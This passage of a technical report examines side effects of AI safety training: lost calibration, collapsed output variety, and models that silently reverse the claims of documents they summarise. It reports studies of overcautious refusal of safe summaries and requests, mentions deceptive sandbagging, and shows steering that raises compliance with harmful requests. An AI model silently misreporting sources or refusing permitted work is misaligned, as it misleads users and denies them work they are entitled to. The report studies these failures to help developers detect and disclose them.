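They also tested the better calibration in a program that looked up documents whenever the model's confidence in a trivia answer fell below a threshold. Before the fine-tuning, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions that triggered a search only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all the model's confidence scores were close to zero or one. Afterwards, changing the threshold gave real control over how often the program searched. At 70%, it searched for 58% of the questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain from searching for all of them.

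Developers can also use steering to correct the confidence a model states. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found that steering against an "overconfidence" direction usually worked best at moderate strength. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) chose a separate strength for each question and cut expected calibration error by a factor of four to seven, but it averaged 50 samples per question. Both methods could have side effects like those Ong and colleagues measured.

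Preventing the damage during preference training seems harder. Huang and colleagues capped how far DPO can widen the gap between two answers. With the cap, Mistral-7B made only 2% fewer confident errors than with ordinary DPO after one pass through the data. After eight passes it made 35% fewer, but ECE was still 0.33.

Any method that retrains the model could also weaken the safety change, so the developer should measure the harmful share again afterwards.

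### Where variety is lost

A model's outputs for the same prompt can also become more alike. This loss of variety matters for writing stories, simulating populations and detecting uncertainty.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open model Olmo 3 through its training. They drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how far apart the outputs were in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety:

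| Version | Demonstrations | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think and Instruct models went through the same kinds of training but lost variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this mainly to the data. Two other models generated all of Think's demonstrations, while Instruct's came from more sources. Instruct's training also started from the Think model, so the data wasn't the only difference between them. Switching off Think's step-by-step reasoning didn't restore the variety.

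Training on demonstrations can therefore be good for calibration but bad for variety, because it makes a model match its data, including how narrow the data are. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found that larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller base models, but larger post-trained models wrote less varied stories than smaller post-trained models, probably because the larger ones fit the narrow data more closely.

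To preserve variety, Springer and colleagues put a short note on topic, setting and characters before each document in the original training. In post-training, they teach the model to write a response that fits such a note, without changing how it chooses notes. At run time, the model first draws a note and then writes a response to fit it. On a story test, this closed about 85% of the gap in variety between a post-trained model and its base model. But a method that preserves the original mix of topics presumably preserves the harmful ones too, which is a drawback for safety.

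Some loss of variety is desirable. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct programs on one set of programming problems, 38% of the loss they had measured remained. Most of the loss therefore came from producing fewer wrong programs. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained. We can make the same comparison for safety by measuring the variety of safe outputs before and after the change. Conditioning on safety would preserve that variety, while replacing harmful outputs with a stock refusal would reduce it.

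### When samples stop disagreeing

A common way to detect uncertainty is to ask a model the same question several times. Suppose that, in ten samples, a model dates a treaty to 1912 five times, 1915 three times and 1920 twice. The entropy of these groups is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03, a sign that the model's answers are unreliable. If all ten samples give the same date, the entropy is zero whether the date is right or wrong, so the method can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones once a model always repeats itself.

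*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) compared the variety of answers from the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 TruthfulQA questions. Ten samples per question fell into an average of 9.26 distinct groups with the base model and 3.58 with the post-trained one. All ten fell into a single group for 1% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the post-trained one.

The loss is usually smaller than in those figures. Liu cut the answers off at 40 tokens and grouped them by shared pairs of letters. In a smaller test with the post-trained model, raising the limit to 200 tokens increased the number of groups from 3.02 to 8.30. Other post-trained models also kept more variety, with 7.27 groups for a small Llama model and 7.87 for Mistral-7B. Tülu 3 hardly changed, from 9.46 groups to 9.31.

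Huang and colleagues' test also included Tülu 3, whose confident errors rose from 63 to 852. The two studies used different questions, but together they suggest that a model can become overconfident without becoming repetitive. A developer who measures only calibration or only variety could miss a problem with the other.

When samples repeat, disagreement between them becomes a much worse measure of uncertainty. An uncertainty score can be judged by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. Huang and colleagues found that disagreement between samples scored 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on post-trained ones. Raising the temperature didn't solve the problem. At a temperature of 1, Mistral-7B still repeated 44% of its confident errors, and only 12% of its new samples contained the right answer.

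Token probabilities keep some of the lost information. On questions where all ten samples agreed, Liu found that the average entropy of the next-token probabilities scored 0.60, compared with exactly 0.5 for disagreement. Entropy is still too weak a signal to rely on alone.

### Testing the safety change alone

Developers can't count on published results to check calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The report on GPT-4, an older model, did include calibration results.

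As with realism, the developer should compare copies of the model from just before and just after the safety change, using the same questions and format. Suppose each copy gives 200 answers with at least 95% confidence, and 6 are wrong before the change and 20 after. The error rate has risen from 3% to 10%, with a standard error of about 2.4 points on the difference, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase. The evaluator should also record accuracy, ECE and the Brier score, because a change in accuracy can change the other two.

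*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that calibration can shift considerably after one more pass through the training data and differs between runs with different random seeds. If the change involved fine-tuning, the developer can therefore fine-tune a third copy for the same time on harmless examples. If that copy's calibration worsens just as much, the safety examples aren't the cause.

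The test questions should cover the subject of the change as well as everything else. *Delete and Retain* (2025) removed one category from a program that sorts documents. The program's confidence on documents in the other categories hardly changed, but it confidently misclassified documents from the removed category. After concept erasure, a language model may likewise give confident wrong answers about the erased concept, when a well-calibrated answer would often be "I don't know".

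## Checking that the change is honest

A safety change is dishonest when it gives the user a false belief. An output can be very unlikely under the learned distribution without doing that. For example, most C programmers leave out the overflow check, but a model that includes it doesn't mislead a user who asked for a working function.

The false belief can be about what the user asked for. If a teacher requests a flawed program for a class on finding bugs and unknowingly gets a repaired one, the students will look for a bug that isn't there. The belief can also be about a source, if a summary contradicts the document it summarizes. Or it can be about how the model would answer a direct question. For example, a model might tell a nurse that nothing is known about a drug interaction that it describes correctly in other conversations.

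*Silent substitution* means replacing what the user asked for with something safer without telling them. Prompt rewriting does this if a user asks for a dying soldier and gets a tired one with no note about the change. Safe completion doesn't have to do this. GPT-5, for example, told the user that it was leaving out the figures for the pyrotechnic charge.

### One leaflet, three safe summaries

Suppose a health agency uses a model to screen leaflets for parents. One leaflet reports a study concluding that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs. This is dangerous advice because sleeping on the back reduces the risk of sudden infant death. The agency asks the model for a one-sentence summary.

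| Response | What the model writes | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | I can't summarise this leaflet. | Has someone read it |
| Labelled change | The leaflet says infants should sleep on their stomachs. [Note: this contradicts medical advice.] | Rejects the leaflet |
| Silent substitution | The leaflet says infants should sleep on their backs. | Approves the leaflet |

None of these responses endorses the dangerous advice, so an evaluator who checked only for harmful content would pass all three. The silent substitution even contains good advice, but it is the only response that leads the agency to hand out the leaflet.

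If a parent instead asks how to put a baby to bed, the model should simply recommend laying the baby on its back, regardless of the advice in the leaflet.

### How often models misreport a source

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 940 pairs of documents averaging 264 words each. Both documents in a pair describe a large study by several institutions in the same words, except for the study's conclusion, which agrees with the model's beliefs in one version and conflicts with them in the other. The topics include health, stereotypes, simple facts, mathematics and politics.

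The researchers asked 22 models, some of them saved partway through post-training, to summarise each document in one sentence. Another model, Qwen-2.5 32B, compared every summary with its source. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim at full strength, with or without a separate disclaimer. The main measure is:

gap = faithful share when the model agrees with the claim − faithful share when it disagrees

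For example, the preference-trained version of Tülu 3 70B faithfully summarised 96.7% of the documents it agreed with and 65.5% of those it disagreed with, a gap of 31.2 points. Across the 22 models, the gap ranged from 3.8 points, for a small Tülu 3 model trained only on demonstrations without safety examples, to 32.3 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every model was faithful at least 94% of the time when it agreed, so the failures don't come from an inability to summarise.

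Larger models usually had larger gaps. Llama 3.1's gap was 7.2 points with 8 billion parameters and 26.1 with 70 billion. But after training on demonstrations alone, the larger Tülu 3 model had the smaller gap (4.2 points, compared with 6.3), so size alone doesn't cause the problem.

The overall gap hides large differences in what models do instead of summarising faithfully. Here are the results for the 386 documents whose claims conflicted with the models' beliefs on safety topics, which cover health, science and stereotypes:

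| Model | Faithful | Open refusal | Silent reversal | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 70B, after demonstrations | 90.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 2.8% |
| Tülu 3 70B, after preference training | 36.3% | 0% | 46.9% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 60.4% | 1.3% | 14.5% | 23.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.0% | 46.6% | 1.3% | 10.1% |

Preference training turned Tülu 3 from a mostly faithful summariser into one that reported the opposite of the source nearly half the time. Claude gave a faithful summary almost as rarely, but it usually refused openly, which the health agency would notice. Gemma 3 27B was faithful 81% of the time. In 24% of its summaries, it reported the claim and added a separate disclaimer, which shows that a model can distance itself from a harmful claim without concealing it.

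The gap overstates concealment because it counts open refusals as unfaithful. Across all topics, Claude was unfaithful to 33.3% of the documents it disagreed with, and refusals account for 19.4 of those percentage points. Corrections added after a summary also count as unfaithful, although the reader can see them. So does writing that a study "claims" something when the document says the study confirmed it, although many careful editors would prefer "claims". An evaluator who wants to measure dishonesty should count silent reversals separately.

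Asking models to reason before summarising often made them less faithful, and it widened the gap for Llama 3.1 70B from 26.1 to 40.7 points. When GPT-4o's reasoning went wrong, it was most often about the document's structure and never mentioned whether the claim was true, so a person monitoring it would have had no warning of a reversal.

In its reasoning, Claude usually argued that the document was misinformation, and only 10.3% of its summaries of claims it disagreed with were then faithful. Its suspicion was reasonable, because the researchers had invented the studies. But it was also suspicious of documents whose conclusions it accepted, and summarised only 42.4% of those faithfully.

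### Whether safety training is the cause

To test the cause, Zahraei and colleagues post-trained Llama 3.1 8B themselves with Tülu 3's data, once in full and once without the examples that an AI classifier had marked as related to safety. They replaced the missing examples with repeats of the others, so that both versions had the same amount of training. The table shows the gap in points:

| Training | Safety topics | Facts and mathematics | All topics |
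|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, all data | 17.1 | 10.0 | 9.7 |
| Demonstrations, no safety data | 14.9 | 10.3 | 8.7 |
| Preference training, all data | 40.4 | 20.8 | 21.8 |
| Preference training, no safety data | 32.9 | 25.0 | 20.2 |

Removing the safety data reduced the gap on safety topics by 7.5 points, or about 29 of 386 documents, after preference training. About four-fifths of the gap remained. The 2.2-point reduction after demonstrations alone amounts to eight or nine documents and could be due to chance.

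Zahraei and colleagues call safety data a primary driver of unfaithfulness on safety topics, but their experiment supports only the weaker claim that safety data contribute to it. The classifier may have missed some safety examples. But the gap on facts and mathematics is large, and no safety rule prevents a model from reporting that a document gives the wrong integral of x³. This suggests a more general tendency to correct falsehoods.

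Models might learn this habit from ordinary preference data. The researchers wrote pairs of faithful and unfaithful answers and scored them with Tülu 3's reward model, which predicts which answer people would prefer. For simple facts, it scored the unfaithful answer higher 77% of the time. But it scored the faithful answer higher for most claims about stereotypes, even though models often reversed the source on that subject, so preference data can't be the whole explanation.

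The measurements are fairly reliable. Five people labelled 100 of the outputs as faithful or not, and their majority verdict matched the AI judge's every time. All 100 came from one model, though, so the judge may be less accurate on outputs from other models.

A bigger limitation is that the documents present false claims as the findings of large institutions, which a model seldom sees in ordinary use. When the researchers gave seven models 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation, between 37% and 46% of the summaries were unfaithful, usually because they weakened the wording. Only two of 4,592 responses, including those in which the models reasoned first, silently reversed a post's meaning. The 46.9% for Tülu 3 therefore shows what preference training can do to a model, but it isn't an estimate of how often users receive reversed summaries.

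### Attempts to restore faithful reporting

The simplest remedy is an instruction to report only what the document states, without adding knowledge, opinion or judgment. On claims the model disagreed with, this instruction raised the share of faithful outputs from 78.6% to 96.1% for GPT-4o and from 83.2% to 97.0% for DeepSeek-V3. Even so, when a document claimed that any dose of nuclear radiation kills immediately, GPT-4o summarised it as a study refuting that claim.

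The instruction made four of the fifteen models tested less faithful. For Gemma 3 12B, the share fell from 86.7% to 80.1% because the instruction also banned the disclaimers that had let the model report a claim while disagreeing with it. A better instruction might ask for the summary first and allow a clearly separate note afterwards.

Zahraei and colleagues also repeated Tülu 3 8B's preference training with 1,119 pairs in which the preferred answer faithfully summarized a claim the model disagreed with. The model's gap was 6.3 points before any preference training, 21.6 after the usual preference training, and 10.7 after training with the new pairs. The new pairs avoided much of the usual damage but didn't make the model more faithful to those documents than it had been at the start. The researchers didn't measure whether the retrained model was still safe.

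Steering may also help. On 100 documents, it raised Gemma 3 27B's share of faithful outputs from 76% to 93%, but the effect collapsed at about twice the best strength.

### Accurate answers that go missing

A model can also leave a user misinformed by saying too little. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a loss of truthfulness "by omission". It happens when a safety mechanism reacts to a sensitive word in a harmless question and blocks an accurate answer.

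In their example, someone asks whether Black people commit more crimes than white people. One answer is a flat refusal. The other, which they label truthful, lists crime rates for six racial groups and attributes them to the FBI. All six figures end in 44.6 or 44.9, which strongly suggests the model made them up. The refusal withholds information, but the detailed answer is probably worse, because a reader could mistake invented statistics for official ones. A useful answer would link to the published figures and explain what they measure.

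Their experiments provide only indirect evidence that safety training suppresses facts, because they tested the reverse, whether making a model more truthful makes it less safe. They steered Llama 3 8B away from false answers and measured its accuracy on TruthfulQA, along with how often it complied with harmful requests from a benchmark called AdvBench:

| Steering strength | TruthfulQA accuracy | Harmful requests that succeeded |
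|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% |

The researchers found that some of the model's components influence both false answers and refusals, which may explain why strong steering affects both. They suggest that aggressive safety training suppressed factual knowledge. But strong steering can disrupt refusals for other reasons, and the results don't show that the unsteered model refused because it was withholding facts it could have stated.

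Better evidence comes from direct tests of excessive caution, such as the one in which Dream-Instruct refused more than half of the safe requests. Users can at least see those refusals. After concept erasure, however, Zephyr answered a vaccine question with fluent nonsense, and the user had no sign that a safety change was responsible. A developer who erases knowledge should therefore train the model to respond that it can't help with the topic, even though fluent text scores better on tests of writing quality.

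### What developers' own rules require

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company's models should behave. The October 2025 version says that if the assistant can't fulfill an instruction, it "should be explicit about this" and then carry out the remaining instructions, or refuse if there is no way to proceed. This sentence directly follows one about instructions beyond the assistant's capabilities, so on its own it doesn't settle what the assistant should do when it withholds help for safety.

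In the same version, OpenAI promises ChatGPT users "transparency into the important rules and reasons" behind a model's behaviour. It says it provides this mainly by publishing the document, and commits to telling people more when it significantly adapts behaviour, for example through hidden system messages. This commitment covers general rules, so a user who has read them still won't know whether a particular answer left something out. OpenAI also acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the document.

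OpenAI revised the Model Spec on August 18, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the revision clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), as quoted in thezvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, says that when Claude helps with all or part of a task, it should either do its best or make clear where it is falling short. The constitution rules out "deceptively sandbagging", which means deliberately giving a worse answer while implying that it is the best Claude can do.

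When Claude isn't helping, it should be open about that, as a "transparent conscientious objector", though it may keep its reasons to itself. The blogger thezvi considers this a good rule for people too. The constitution, as thezvi quotes it, holds Claude to a higher standard of honesty than most people because people will need to be able to trust what AIs tell them as these systems become more capable and influential.

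Under this rule, Claude could refuse to summarise the leaflet or add a warning to its summary, but it couldn't reverse the advice. The test results mostly fit this rule, since Claude reversed the advice in only 1.3% of the documents on safety topics. But it refused to summarise 46.6% of them, which is hard to reconcile with the constitution's aim that Claude be exceptionally helpful, because a summary with a warning would have been honest and useful.

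### A disclosure procedure

A developer can use the following procedure for any safety change, whether it works through the prompt, the weights or a filter.

1. **Record the request before changing it.** If software rewrites a prompt, keep the original, because nobody can tell what changed without it.
2. **Ask whether the user would act differently if they knew about the change.** A programmer wouldn't reject a function because it includes an overflow check, so an ordinary code comment is enough. The health agency would act differently, and so would a history teacher who wanted to show the suffering in a trench.
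3. **If so, say what kind of change it was, next to the output.** For the trench, the note could read "This picture leaves out the injuries you asked for." A general policy page doesn't tell the user which outputs it affected.
4. **Keep the note separate from the source's own words.** A reader should be able to tell which part of a summary comes from the leaflet and which part is the model's warning.
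5. **If there is nowhere to put a note, refuse.** Another program may read the output and discard any text it doesn't expect. It should then receive an error code instead of a substitute that looks like a normal result.
6. **Test for silent changes.** Run the model from just before and just after the safety change on matched documents like those of Zahraei and colleagues. Count faithful outputs, labelled changes, refusals and silent reversals separately, and have people read a sample.

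The last step needs enough documents to detect a harmful difference. A rise in silent reversals from 2% to 8% is unlikely to be chance with 200 documents, but with only 50 the same rise is from one reversal to four, which could easily be chance.

The main objection to disclosure is that explaining a change can reveal the harmful detail. For example, a would-be poisoner can learn what to look for by reading that the model left out a particular catalyst because the reaction fails without it. Attackers can also use these explanations to learn which wording triggers the safety change, and then try other wording.

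However, the user needs to know only that something is missing and roughly what it is. "I've left out the preparation steps" doesn't name a catalyst, and readers can already see that the steps aren't there. The constitution allows this because it distinguishes withholding a reason from hiding a refusal. If even the category would reveal too much, the model can decline the whole request in general terms. Attackers can still learn something by trying many versions of a request, but they can learn the same things from ordinary refusals, and developers can monitor for repeated attempts.

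A false recipe can be more dangerous than a refusal, even if it might waste an attacker's time. A model often can't tell an attacker from a chemist or a worried parent, and a wrong figure given to the chemist or the parent could cause the injury that the safety change was meant to prevent.
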